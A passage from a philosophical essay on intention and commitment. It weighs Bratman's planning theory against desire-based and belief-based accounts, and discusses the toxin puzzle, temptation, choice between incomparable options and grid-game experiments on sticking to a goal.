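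Bratman's example about the control of conduct is a student who most wants to go to the library at noon. At noon he may start wondering whether to go to a concert instead, because he has not settled the matter. Sinhababu replies that a desire moves people when it combines with a belief about means, and that if there is a further problem, Bratman has not said what it is. Tolvanen thinks Bratman has identified the problem, which is that someone can have the desire and all the relevant beliefs and still regard the question as open. The three conditions exclude this undecided student, since they require that he would set off without further reasoning. But Bratman can agree that a student who intends to go would do this, and add that he would do it *because* he has settled on going. Reducing intention to desire and belief requires showing that desires and beliefs are enough to make him set off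 without further reasoning.

An intention also sets a standard that the agent can fail to meet. If the student sees that it is noon, still intends to go now, and stays in his chair, he makes what Anscombe called a mistake of performance, not of judgement. He makes no such mistake when he leaves a desire unsatisfied. The strength of his desire explains why he usually gets up, but not why staying seated is a failure. Sinhababu does not claim that it explains this, because he says he is not giving an account of what makes action rational.

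The inertia of intentions has two parts. One is that people stop deliberating once they have decided. In 1998 Ridge explained this by adding another desire to the definition of intention, a desire not to deliberate further unless new information turns up. Sinhababu objects that desires direct attention to their objects, so people with this desire would keep watching their own minds for signs of deliberation. He also objects that someone with nothing better to do might happily go on deliberating despite having an intention. Both objections seem right. Sinhababu argues instead that people do not constantly reconsider their beliefs either, so we need to explain why they reopen a question, not why they leave it closed.

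He adds that intentions are only as stable as the desires in them. For example, Susie intends to break up with Robert tonight, and she already knows how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. She learns nothing new when she sees him, but she changes her mind because the sight of him strengthens her desire to stay. Similarly, a hungry man at a pie-eating contest intends to eat three pies but reconsiders after the first, as his hunger fades. The account therefore explains why some intentions last longer than others.

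But Sinhababu's account makes intentions too fragile in cases like Mara's. When the forecast gets slightly worse, the force of her desire for the lake falls to 5.6, against 6.0 for working, so the desire for the lake would no longer win if she believed the train was about to leave. On Sinhababu's account, she has stopped intending to go, even if she heard the forecast while brushing her teeth and gave it no thought. Tolvanen concludes that, in general, an intention of this kind disappears as soon as the desire and beliefs can no longer produce enough force. Bratman would say that Mara still intends to go. Sinhababu's account explains her behaviour while nothing changes, but it does not explain resistance to small changes, and it provides no norm against dropping an intention whenever a competing desire becomes stronger.

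The other part of inertia is that an intention excludes conflicting plans. Sinhababu explains this by the agent's beliefs about their own future. Suppose that at eight in the morning Mike believes that at noon he will form an intention to go to the library, and will go. He has no wish to go now, but he cannot seriously plan to be somewhere else at noon, just as he can't intend to issue a papal bull at noon if he believes that he will not be Pope. People who intend to do something usually believe that they will do it, and this belief rules out conflicting plans in the same way. If Tim intends to stay at a film from six to eight and also to be at a restaurant at seven, he has inconsistent beliefs about his evening.

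This is the best of the explanations, because it can explain a norm as well as a habit. If Tim ought not to have inconsistent beliefs, he ought not to have intentions that involve such beliefs. The explanation fails when someone intends to do something without believing that he will. Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop but does not believe that he will, since he may forget. He would still be open to criticism if he also intended to ride home without stopping. A desire theorist could reply, as Levy does, that Bratman's video game example shows the norm is weaker than Bratman thinks, though Bratman denies that the player intends to hit each target.

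Hume observed that a desire prompts further reasoning by making us look for whatever might cause its object or result from it. Someone may know everything he needs to work out how to enter his house without a key, but work it out only when he has locked himself out. On election night, supporters calculate how many votes their party needs from the areas still counting, although they can no longer affect the result. In the same way, someone who wants to go to the library starts thinking about buses, and his desire then combines with a belief about one of them to produce an intention to catch it.

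*A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, by Beddor and Goldstein, describes two patterns that an explanation of this kind has to cover. The first concerns means and side effects. Carol intends to get drunk, and she believes that she must buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. If she is rational, she intends to buy the alcohol, but she need not intend the hangover. The second pattern is a limit on what anyone can intend. The police can intend to arrest whoever committed a murder, but they cannot intend that there has been a murder, because they have no control over that. Beddor and Goldstein explain both patterns by treating an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. Anyone who seriously considers an end is under pressure to consider the means to it, so Carol is deciding whether to buy alcohol as well as whether to drink it, but she is not deciding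 whether to have a hangover.

Beddor and Goldstein argue that existing theories of desire do not explain these patterns, but Sinhababu's conditions explain them fairly well. He holds that a desire for a goal extends to each event that leads to it, so Carol's desire extends to buying alcohol but not to the hangover, which does not lead to anything she wants. And nothing the police can do now would make it more likely that there has been a murder. Beddor and Goldstein themselves sketch a way to identify what someone is deciding about by asking which acts she believes will help satisfy her desires. So these patterns in what people intend do not show that intentions are a separate state from desires.

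The requirement on Carol is harder to derive. If she never forms an intention to buy alcohol, then on Sinhababu's account her desire for an end has failed to produce a desire for the means, perhaps because something distracted her. For Bratman, and for Beddor and Goldstein, she has also violated a requirement.

The norms on intentions do not by themselves refute the claim that an intention is a kind of desire. A promise consists of words spoken in certain circumstances, and it binds the speaker although most of her words do not. Perhaps a desire in the right position is likewise subject to norms that do not apply to other desires. The desire theorist would need to explain why those norms apply to desires in that position, but he could borrow Bratman's explanation that people with limited time get more of what they want if they keep their plans consistent and fill in the details. That explanation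 does not require plans to be anything more than desires and beliefs.

### Two equal roads

Bratman has another argument, which does not depend on norms alone. A driver going to San Francisco can take Route 101 or Route 280 and has no reason to prefer either. Suppose her desire to arrive has strength 10, and each route would raise her chance of arriving on time from 0 to 0.9. The force in favour of each is then 10 × 0.9 = 9.0. She picks Route 101, which will require her to turn right at Page Mill Road.

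This is a Buridan case, and most of the theories above have difficulty with it. On Davidson's view, the driver must judge that one route is better, but she thinks that neither is. If she need only judge a route to be *no worse*, she could intend to take both. Eugene Chislenko has defended Davidson by suggesting that the ass can drift until it is slightly nearer to one pile of hay. This doesn't help with incomparable aims, where a small advantage doesn't decide the matter. Audi's definition excludes an intention whenever there is an equally strong rival. Sinhababu requires the force for an act to be greater than the force against it, so in a tie the driver is not ready to take either route.

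The driver does pick a route, but Bratman does not claim to explain which one. He says that his desires, beliefs and intentions may not explain why he chooses one box of Cheerios over another, and that the only explanation may be in his nervous system. He asks instead what has changed in the driver when she gets to Page Mill Road. Her desires for the two routes are still equally strong, at 9.0 each, so if nothing else counts, she might as well compare the routes again. On the planning view, she turns right because she has settled on Route 101, and it would be irrational to drive past the turning while still intending to take that route.

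Tolvanen suggests that the driver has formed a new desire to take Route 101. A strength of only 0.1 would make the totals 9.1 to 9.0 in favor of that route. But it is hard to say where this desire comes from. If she wants to take Route 101 only to get to San Francisco, the desire adds no force of its own, because Sinhababu counts a desire for a means only once, together with the desire it serves. If she wants to take it for its own sake, she has created a basic desire just by choosing, which belief-desire theorists traditionally say people cannot do.

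Sinhababu describes Tanya, who switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar because the strengths of her desires fluctuate slightly. The driver's desires might also fluctuate, so that the tie between the two routes never lasts, but then we should expect her to keep switching too. If both routes remained open at three more junctions, and at each one the driver's desires were equally likely to favour either route, the chance that she would keep to Route 101 throughout would be only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. People driving to San Francisco usually keep to their route more reliably than that.

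A better reply is that the driver's choice of Route 101 has made it easier to carry on than to switch. She is already in the right-hand lane, and she would have to rethink her route if she switched. If her desire to avoid this trouble adds 0.2 to Route 101, that route leads by 9.0 to 8.8. This explanation adds some new beliefs about where she is but no new desire, because wanting an easy drive is an ordinary desire she already had.

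Bratman can answer by supposing that the lanes are equally convenient and that the driver rather enjoys thinking about routes. If she still turns right without comparing the routes again, something other than the balance of her desires has lasted from her choice to the junction. The desire theorist's best answer is that her desire to arrive has combined with her belief about Route 101 but not with her belief about Route 280. According to Tolvanen, Sinhababu made this idea explicit when he restated his account in 2017. Sinhababu would also have to allow that a desire can move someone to act when another is equally strong, provided that the other has not yet combined with a belief about means.

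This seems a good answer, but anyone who gives it concedes much of Bratman's view. The connection can last for hours, guide the driver's steering and keep her from considering the other road, which is most of what Bratman meant by an intention. The remaining dispute is whether the connection is a state in its own right or a feature of the desire and belief it connects.

### Intention as a kind of belief

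Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya instead hold that an intention is, at least in part, a belief about what one is doing or will do. On their view, when the driver picks Route 101, she comes to believe that she will take it. People do express intentions in the words of a prediction ("I'm going to take the 101"), and, as Grice noticed, it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." The view would also explain why contradictory intentions are irrational.

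A woman may expect to trip over a step without intending to, so not every belief about one's own future is an intention. Harman came to hold that such a belief is an intention only if it can guide and motivate action through practical thought. In 1989, Velleman described intentions as self-fulfilling expectations, which a general desire to know what one is doing helps fulfill. Bratman objected that this desire should then also move the woman to trip, since tripping would confirm her expectation.

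The main difficulty is that, before the driver chooses, she has no better evidence that she will take Route 101 than that she will take Route 280. If choosing Route 101 consists in coming to believe that she will take it, she forms that belief without sufficient evidence. Grice called this "licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman reply that she may form the belief because she knows that it will come true once she has formed it. But the same reasoning would allow someone to believe that he can leap across a chasm, so long as believing it would get him across. Setiya therefore limits the exemption from needing prior evidence to certain cases, such as when people know how to do what they intend. That fits the driver, but it is a special rule for beliefs that are intentions, which makes them look less like ordinary beliefs.

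People also seem to do things intentionally without believing that they are doing them. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and does not know whether he is succeeding. Setiya therefore weakened his claim so that, roughly, the man need only be more confident that he is making ten copies than he would otherwise be. Sinhababu replied with the example of Bridget, who fidgets by bouncing in her chair. A wizard has falsely told her that if she ever intends to bounce, she will sit still and only seem to herself to be bouncing. She then has to bounce to escape a demon, and she does so intentionally while 99 per cent sure that she is sitting still. Tolvanen answers that we should compare her with a Bridget whose fidgeting had stopped, who would be even less confident that she was bouncing. The example is too strange to settle much, and the problem about evidence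 is more serious.

### Changing only the intention

The clearest way to decide between these views would be to find two people with the same desires and beliefs who differ only in what they intend. For example, two drivers might both be indifferent between the routes, while one has settled on Route 101 and the other on Route 280. Each would normally expect to take the route she has picked, so their beliefs would differ too. To keep their beliefs the same, we can add that both are forgetful, and each thinks she is equally likely to end up on either road.

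The drivers still differ in one belief, because each believes that she has *decided* on a particular route. This belief probably influences what she does, since a driver who misremembered her decision would likely follow her memory. But it can't be a desire theorist's whole explanation, because it is a belief about an intention, and he still has to say what makes it true.

We could also measure how much it takes to change a driver's mind. Suppose a driver has chosen Route 101, and her other choices show that the trouble of switching counts for 0.2. We then tell her about small improvements to Route 280, without asking her to choose again. If only the balance of forces matters, she should switch once the force in favour of Route 280 rises above 9.2. If she keeps to Route 101 until it reaches 9.7, Bratman would attribute the extra 0.5 to the inertia of her intention. A desire theorist might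 say that she likes to finish what she has started, but would then need to find signs of that desire in her other behaviour. Experiments in which people steer towards one of two equally good destinations come close to this test. They would support the view that intention is a state separate from desire only if people stuck to their first choice more than their dislike of switching could explain.

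## When it is rational to stick to a choice between conflicting aims

Suppose Mara decided on Friday to go to the lake, and on Saturday morning she works out again which option her desires favour. Under the good forecast, the lake still leads by 6.3 to 6.0, so she would go even if she had decided nothing. Under the slightly worse forecast, working leads by 6.0 to 5.6. If she goes anyway because she had decided to, she knowingly takes the option that now serves her desires less well. Her commitment therefore seems either to make no difference or to make her act irrationally.

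Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, treats this as a puzzle about which point of view counts. It often seems rational to carry out an intention even if one would have dropped it after reconsidering. But when Mara acts on Saturday, it is hard to see why her view from Friday should outrank her current one.

On most Saturdays the dilemma does not arise, because Mara doesn't reconsider her choice, a habit Bratman defends. The harder cases are those in which she has reconsidered, or can see the answer without doing so.

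### Why a decision is not a reason

The simplest solution would be to say that deciding to do something gives a person a new reason to do it, but then a mistaken choice could become right just because someone had made it. If Mara's decision counted for 0.5, the lake would lead by 6.1 to 6.0 under the slightly worse forecast, and she would be right to go. She would be right even if she had already heard that forecast when she decided, and chose the lake only because she got the sum wrong.

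Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. It looks worse when the decision is foolish. If a man decides on a whim to walk home barefoot through the snow, he has no reason to do it, and his decision doesn't give him one. Many philosophers have thought that intentions are reasons, but Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argued that they are not. Bratman agrees that Mara's decision gives her no additional reason to choose the lake.

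If intentions give no reasons, though, it is puzzling that they can make people irrational. The man in the snow knows that he must take off his shoes to carry out his plan. If he goes on intending to walk barefoot and never intends to take them off, he is irrational, although he has no reason to take them off. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, solves the puzzle by distinguishing two claims:

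1. The man has reason to see to it that, if he intends the walk, he intends to take off his shoes.
2. If the man intends the walk, he has reason to intend to take off his shoes.

The first claim is harmless, because the man can also comply with it by giving up the walk. The second is bootstrapping, and Broome argues that it does not follow from the first. People who infer it make a mistake that is also common with the word "necessarily". Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor, but it doesn't follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year.

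Joseph Raz thought that the second claim does follow from the first. Since he also rejected bootstrapping, he concluded that the first claim can't be true in general. On his view, we have reason to be rational agents because our rational abilities let us achieve good things, but we may have no reason to satisfy a particular requirement on a particular occasion. He argued that a person can avoid breaking the requirement either by giving up the end or by taking the means, and therefore has a reason to do each, though not to do both.

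Broome's counterexample is someone who has good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. She could do so by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself. She has a reason to do one or the other, but no reason at all to kill herself. This seems decisive against Raz's step. Broome regards it as an open question whether people always have reason to do what rationality requires. He once wrote as if they did, which he now puts down to carelessness.

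Whichever of them is right, the requirement to take the means to one's ends won't help Mara decide whether to keep her plan on Saturday. It requires only that her intentions at any one time fit together. She can satisfy it by catching the train to the lake or by giving up both the trip and the train. So we still need to know whether having made a plan is itself a reason to keep it.

### A million dollars for an intention

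*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the best-known test case. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account hours before she would drink it.

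She cannot intend tonight to drink the toxin while planning to change her mind in the morning, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend. The contract forbids her from giving herself a separate reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

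We can give her desire for the money a strength of 1,000 and her desire to avoid the illness a strength of 10. When the afternoon comes, she will know whether the money is in her account.

| Tomorrow afternoon | The money has arrived | The money has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks the toxin | 990 | −10 |
| She does not drink it | 1,000 | 0 |

In both columns she does better by 10 if she does not drink. Sinhababu's formula gives the same result. Drinking cannot raise the probability that she has the money, so the force in favour of drinking is 1,000 × 0 = 0, while the force against it is 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. She can work this out at midnight, so she does not then believe that drinking would make anything she wants more likely. Having such a belief is one of Sinhababu's conditions for an intention. An agent of the belief-desire kind who understands the offer therefore can't intend to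 drink, however much she would like to intend it.

Kavka drew a similar conclusion about intentions in general. He took them to be dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands we give ourselves. If they were commands, the woman could watch the clock and issue one at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink. Kavka compared this with belief, since people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them. Most commentators have asked whether it would be rational to form the intention, but Mele (2021) points out in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that the puzzle is also about whether anyone could form it.

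Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, takes from Howard Sobel a case with a smaller offer. Someone will get a nickel now if he now intends to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and he can keep the nickel whether or not he hands the pencil over. A rational person could surely form this intention, although he too has a reason to intend and none to act. Kavka can probably accept the example, because he limited his claim to cases where the agent has substantial reasons *against* acting, and handing over a pencil is hardly any trouble. But the example does suggest that intentions depend somewhat less on reasons for action than beliefs do on evidence.

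David Gauthier thought a rational person could win the million. According to MacIntosh (2022), he held that the aim of rational choice is for one's life to go as well as possible, and that the right way to deliberate is whichever way best serves this aim, which need not be the way that picks the best action on each occasion. On Gauthier's view, it can be rational to commit oneself to an action and carry it out, even if something else would be better when the time comes, so long as one expects to do better than if one had made no commitment. By this test the woman should drink, because she ends up with 990 if she intends to drink and then does, and would have had 0 without the commitment.

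Not every commitment passes the test. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to burn down his own shop if a rival opens next door, and the rival opens anyway. Burning the shop would leave him worse off than if he had never made the threat, so on Gauthier's view carrying out the threat would be irrational.

Edward McClennen agreed with Gauthier about the toxin, but for a different reason. He recommended *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan and then sticking to it, provided that this accords with a general policy that benefits the chooser. In McClennen's version of the story, the scanner also tests whether the woman can carry out her plan. A woman with a policy of sticking to such plans would pass the test and become rich. McClennen described her problem as coordination between her evening self, who makes the plan, and her afternoon self, who has to drink the toxin. He argued that Bratman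 ought to agree, because Bratman also defends habits of not reconsidering by their long-run benefits, including coordination with one's later self.

Bratman replied that his defence of habits covers only people who keep a plan without examining it, but the woman in the story can see in the afternoon that drinking would gain her nothing and cause her a day of pain. If she drank because the policy is a good one, she would be guilty of what Smart called rule-worship. Bratman accepts that a rational person who understands this will not get the money.

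He did think that McClennen might be right about designing artificial planners. A designer can install whatever policy works best over the long run, including resolute choice, without having to carry it out. Bratman's difficulty arises only for an agent who has to justify both the policy and the act to herself, so he suggested that the standard of reasonable stability might depend on whether we are designing an agent or advising one.

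The main argument for drinking is that resolute people end up with 990 and everyone else with nothing. This shows that being resolute would be useful that evening, but not that drinking is rational. A billionaire could also pay people to believe that the moon is made of cheese, which would make the belief useful without making it rational. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, met the same difficulty in a mathematical model and concluded that the best course of action in the model is irrational. Bratman seems right about the afternoon, though accepting his view means admitting that rational people will sometimes do worse than people who are rational in a looser way.

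Agreements support Gauthier's view better. In one of Mintoff's examples, someone gets thirty dollars now for agreeing to mow a lawn over the next ten weeks while its owner is away. When he mows it in week seven, he has already had the money for weeks, yet nobody would call him irrational. But he has also given his word to someone who trusts him, and he may care about that. It is hard to find a case in which his intention is the only thing that could make mowing the lawn rational.

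Sobel suggested another way to win such prizes. A woman who wants to be sure she won't answer the door might handcuff herself to the stove, and he thought a strong-willed person could do the same mentally by making a decision she cannot revoke. Mintoff objects that the resulting state would not be an intention. A woman in handcuffs may want to open the door more than anything and may struggle to get free, and she doesn't work out how to stay where she is. An irrevocable decision might make someone drink the toxin, but the billionaire is paying for the intention to drink it.

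### Temptation

In the toxin case the agent's preferences stay the same. More often, people abandon a plan because their preferences change for a while. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort 2023) discusses Bratman's example of Ann, who likes a good book after dinner and also likes fine beer with it. If she drinks more than one beer, she can't concentrate on the book. All day she prefers one beer and the book, but when she has finished the first beer she briefly prefers a second.

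The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained such reversals by the way people discount rewards that lie in the future. On a common version of his formula, the present value of a reward is

*V = A / (1 + kD)*

where *A* is its value when it arrives, *D* is the delay and *k* measures the person's impatience. Suppose that the second beer is worth 6 to Ann at seven o'clock, the book is worth 10 at eight, and *k* is 1 per hour. At two in the afternoon, the beer has a present value of 6/6 = 1.0 and the book 10/7, or about 1.4. At seven the beer is worth 6.0 and the book only 10/2 = 5.0.

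| Time | Beer, Ainslie's curve | Book, Ainslie's curve | Beer, constant rate | Book, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 p.m. | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The last two columns use a constant rate of 0.8 per hour, like γ in the Bellman equation. Both rewards shrink in the same proportion with each hour of delay, so the book keeps the higher value all day. An agent who discounts this way may be very impatient, but she never changes her mind merely because a reward is getting closer.

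At seven o'clock Ann faces the dilemma again. She now prefers the beer, though she has learned nothing new. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out three responses. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that she will prefer the beer and accepts that she will have it. A strongly resolute agent follows the preferences she had when she made the plan, but this leaves her little say at the time of acting. Bratman's own response is, roughly, that Ann has good grounds to stick to her plan if she would be glad at the end that she had, and would regret it if she had not.

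This condition separates Ann from the woman with the toxin. At bedtime Ann will be glad she spent the evening with her book, and she would be sorry if she had spent it drinking. The woman who drinks the toxin spends a day in pain for nothing, and she would hardly regret leaving it alone. Bratman can therefore say that Ann should keep her resolution and still reject resolute choice in the toxin case.

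But it isn't obvious why later regret should count for so much. Someone with a very strict upbringing may regret every evening he enjoyed, and this is a poor reason to stay at home. Bratman came to justify the condition by a wider account of when a person's attitudes represent her own standpoint, but *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (Hinchman 2017) explains it by self-trust. On this view, when Ann follows through, she relies on the judgement of the self who made the plan, and the regret that matters is regret at having misplaced or betrayed that trust. This would help explain why the strictly raised man's regret is a poor reason to stay at home, if he has no good reason to trust the self who made his plans.

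Richard Holton observes that temptation usually changes people's minds. By the time Ann orders the second beer, she may well think it is the better choice. If so, she isn't acting against her own judgement, and she is not weak-willed by Davidson's definition. Holton thinks she is weak-willed, because he defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too easily. Davidson's man who gets up to brush his teeth acts against his judgement but breaks no resolution, so on Holton's view he is odd but not weak-willed.

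Holton defines a *resolution* as a pair of intentions. Someone who resolves to give up smoking intends to give up, and also intends not to let anything deflect that intention. The second intention is meant to keep her from reopening the question, so that her judgement does not shift. Holton does not claim that it creates a new reason to give up, which would be bootstrapping.

Alida Liberman objected that the second intention should give way to the same temptation as the first. Suppose a man has resolved to turn off the television and work. If his wish to know what happens next makes another episode seem like a good idea, it should make dropping the whole resolution seem just as good. Liberman proposed replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which has its own source in the person's wish to be someone who carries out her plans.

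Bruxvoort doubts that this is any better. If fresh doughnuts in the office can overcome a woman's desire not to eat one, they can probably also overcome her desire to stick to her resolution. Being effective also doesn't mean keeping every resolution. A runner who follows her training plan exactly, even when her knees hurt, is likely to get injured. According to Bruxvoort, both accounts treat a tempting desire as a force to hold off, but the tempted person experiences it as a reason. Rational people are supposed to respond to reasons, and an intention not to consider them doesn't answer them. She concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that does not feel it.

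That is good advice for the long run but not much use to Ann at seven o'clock. She has a better answer, because Bratman's rule about obvious gains makes an exception for people with a special reason to distrust their judgement. Ann knows from many evenings that the second beer looks better at seven than it did at two or will at eleven. Her resolution only has to remind her that she is a bad judge just then of the reasons she seems to have for drinking it. It doesn't have to outweigh them. The woman with the toxin can't use this answer, because her judgement in the afternoon is sound, and it won't help people who meet a temptation for the first time.

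People can also give in without changing their minds. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) describes a morning when he has decided to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He answers some emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, revises a paragraph and tidies his bibliography. By twenty to twelve the paper is a paragraph and a footnote longer. He never decides to do something else, and he thinks of each of these things as part of his work or a short break from it. This can happen because a decision to write doesn't settle exactly which acts count as writing.

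Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton both overlook this kind of temptation because, in their examples, it is clear how to keep the decision. He seems right, and this limits what resolutions can do. If someone resolves to write but tidies his bibliography instead, without ever reconsidering his decision, an intention not to reconsider doesn't protect him. He needs what Schwenkler calls practical wisdom, the good sense to see that tidying a bibliography is not writing.

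### Swapping between incomparable aims

Ann knows which evening is better when she is not looking at the beer. The case for commitment is different when neither option is better. Suppose Mara can spend next year in one of two jobs. In job A, she would translate a novel she loves, in a city far from her sister. Job B is dull office work in her sister's town. She gives A 10 for the interest of the work and 4 for time with her sister, and she gives B 4 and 10. A third option, A-minus, is the same translation job with a tighter deadline. The deadline would spoil some of the pleasure and some of the weekends with her sister, so she gives A-minus 9 and 3.

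Mara doesn't know how much weight to give the work relative to her sister, but she thinks anything from 30 to 70 per cent would be reasonable.

| Job | Work counts for 70 per cent | Work counts for 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| A-minus | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 5.8 | 8.2 |

A is better than A-minus on every weighting. B is better than both on some weightings and worse than both on others. A and B aren't tied, because if they were exactly equal, A-minus would be worse than B as well as worse than A. A single scale of strengths can't represent this case, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

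Suppose Mara is free to swap one job for another unless the new one is worse on every reasonable weighting. Her year could then go as follows:

1. She has accepted A. The office offers her B, which is not worse than A on every weighting, so she may take it. Somebody else takes A.
2. The publisher then offers her A-minus. It is not worse than B on every weighting, so she may take that too.

She now has A-minus when she could have kept A, so she has lost a full point on every weighting. Her rule allowed both steps, though it would have forbidden her to swap A for A-minus directly.

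A commitment can block the second step. When Mara takes B, she decides which job to do and, in effect, how much her sister counts this year. When the publisher rings, Bratman's filter excludes the offer because it conflicts with what she already intends. The offer gives her little reason to reconsider, since she has already turned down that novel on better terms. An agent who compares her options afresh each time lacks this protection unless she foresees the second offer and plans for both from the start.

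The protection lasts only as long as the commitment does. In a later book, *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome recognises only a small requirement that holds over time, roughly that an intention should not lapse just because the person forgets it. If Mara reconsiders and drops her intention to take B, she violates none of his requirements. His view explains why she will normally stay with B, but not why dropping that intention would be a mistake.

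Ruth Chang has a bolder explanation. She thinks that options like A and B are "on a par", and that this is a fourth way options can compare, besides better, worse and equal. Chang holds that when the reasons in a person's situation don't settle the choice, the person can create a further reason for one option by committing herself to it. If Mara commits herself to being near her sister, this may add 3 points to B. B then scores at least 8.8 against at most 7.2 for A-minus, so she has a reason to turn the publisher down.

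This looks like bootstrapping, but Chang rules out the worst cases by allowing it only where the other reasons have run out. The man who decides to walk home barefoot can't make his walk reasonable, because the snow already counts decisively against it. It is less clear that Chang's view handles keeping a commitment better than Broome's. If Mara can create a reason by committing herself, she can presumably remove it by withdrawing, and then A-minus is open to her again. Chang's view does explain, as Broome's does not, why Mara might later say that she stayed *because* she had committed herself to her sister.

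### Whether changing one's mind can be a mistake in itself

Niko Kolodny is the best-known sceptic about requirements of this kind. In 2005 he argued that we have no reason to be rational as such, and in 2008 he argued that there is no separate requirement for intentions to be consistent. A man who intends both to play basketball and to finish his paper, when he has time for only one, has at least one pointless intention. Its pointlessness gives him reason to drop it, and we don't need a further rule against inconsistency to explain what has gone wrong.

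The same approach works well for many changes of mind. A driver who keeps switching between two equally good roads wastes petrol, and a man who drops his projects every month never finishes one. Both have ordinary reasons not to switch. The sceptic sees nothing wrong with switching when there are no such reasons.

Mara's swaps are a harder test for the sceptic, because she had good enough reasons for each one and still ended up worse off. But the sceptic can reasonably reply that A has already gone when the publisher offers her A-minus. She can't get A back by refusing, so the fact that it was better is no reason to refuse. Looking back, she may wish she had never left A, but she may also wish she had bought a house ten years ago, and she wasn't irrational not to buy one. If she had known in advance that both offers were coming, she would have had an ordinary reason to avoid making both swaps,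 since she could have had A instead.

Bratman's later answer appeals to self-government. He calls going back and forth between incomparable options "shuffling", and thinks that someone who does this fails to govern her own life over time, even if each of her choices looks sensible by itself. Mara first treated her sister as more important than the novel, then treated the novel as more important than her sister, and nothing she had learned in between explains the change. Bratman argues that people who can govern themselves have reason to do so, and that this gives them a reason to carry on as they began.

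Bratman's reason for sticking to a decision comes from the value of a self-governed life, so it does not bring back bootstrapping, in which the bare fact of having decided creates a reason. But because the reason depends on that value, it may not be very strong. A person can surely govern herself and still change her mind once, without new information, about a choice as hard to weigh as one between a sister and a novel. She can also be content to live without much direction, and Bratman then has to explain why she should care about governing herself. His answer is most convincing against someone who keeps switching between aims, but that person usually has plenty of ordinary reasons to stop.

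Bratman and the sceptic will often give the same advice, because ordinary reasons to stay accumulate. After three months in her sister's town, Mara will have a flat, some friends and a niece who expects her on Sundays. If the publisher rings then, she can justify refusing without any theory about commitment. The two views differ mainly about the first evening, when she has signed the contract for B and nothing else in her life has changed.

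## Experiments on how people pursue one of two goals

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, built a game that puts people in much the same position as Bratman's driver, who must choose between two equally good roads. Players steer a hungry figure to either of two restaurants on a 15-by-15 grid. The restaurants are equally good and, in the first version of the game, equally far from the start. The instructions told players to take as few steps as possible, offered a bonus for doing so, and did not mention intentions or commitment.

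The researchers had a computer program play the same maps using a Markov decision process. In each square, the program favours the move with the highest expected reward. It represents an agent who has only beliefs and desires. Because people make mistakes, the researchers added random errors to its moves. These errors make the program less efficient but do not bias it towards either restaurant.

### A drift towards the other restaurant

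Fifty students played ten rounds each. The researchers warned them that every step carried a 10 per cent chance of a "drift", which would push the figure to a neighbouring square. In the first nine rounds the drifts were random. In the tenth, when the player first moved the figure nearer to one restaurant and further from the other, the computer pushed it one square the opposite way. If the figure had been six steps from each restaurant, it was now seven from the one the player had chosen and five from the other, so carrying on took two more steps than switching.

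Of the 50 players, 35 carried on to their first restaurant, but none of the 50 simulated runs did. When the researchers asked afterwards, no player reported noticing anything odd about the last round.

Some of the random drifts had similar effects by chance. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, people went on to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases (73 per cent), while the program did so in 26 of 52. When a drift left the first choice further away, people kept to it in 12 of 14 cases and the program in none of 10. The numbers are small, and the ties are weaker evidence than the rigged drift, because even a slight preference decides between equal options, whereas a player who carried on after the rigged drift gave up two steps.

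Players also differed in how many steps they took before showing where they were heading. Each additional step raised the odds of keeping to the first restaurant by about 22 per cent. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that longer deliberation produces firmer commitment.

### Closing off one restaurant

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens. Bratman treated such self-binding as a special case, but Cheng and colleagues wondered whether people routinely do something similar. They added barriers to the maps so that players came to a crossroads with two equally short paths onward. One path led to a single restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The program favoured neither path.

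Twenty students played 288 rounds of this version. When they met the crossroads immediately or after one step, they took the closed path about 43 or 44 per cent of the time, too close to half to show a clear preference. The figure was 65 per cent after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six. In a final round, a rigged drift left the two restaurants equally far away, and 19 of the 20 students returned to their first choice, compared with 11 of 20 simulated runs.

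The researchers repeated the crossroads game online with 61 people. For about half of them, the researchers altered the maps by moving each restaurant slightly so that both paths led to both restaurants. On the original kind of map, players took the closed path 64 per cent of the time when the crossroads came after four steps, but only 34 per cent when it came immediately. On the altered maps they took the same path about half the time in either case, so the shape of the barriers cannot explain the preference.

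The players kept both restaurants open at first, then shut one off a few steps later. Neither valuing flexibility nor disliking distraction would explain this reversal alone, since the first would always lead a player to take the open path and the second the closed one. People might behave this way if they made up their minds on the way, but the researchers inferred that decision from the number of steps and did not observe it.

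### Settling on the goal after next

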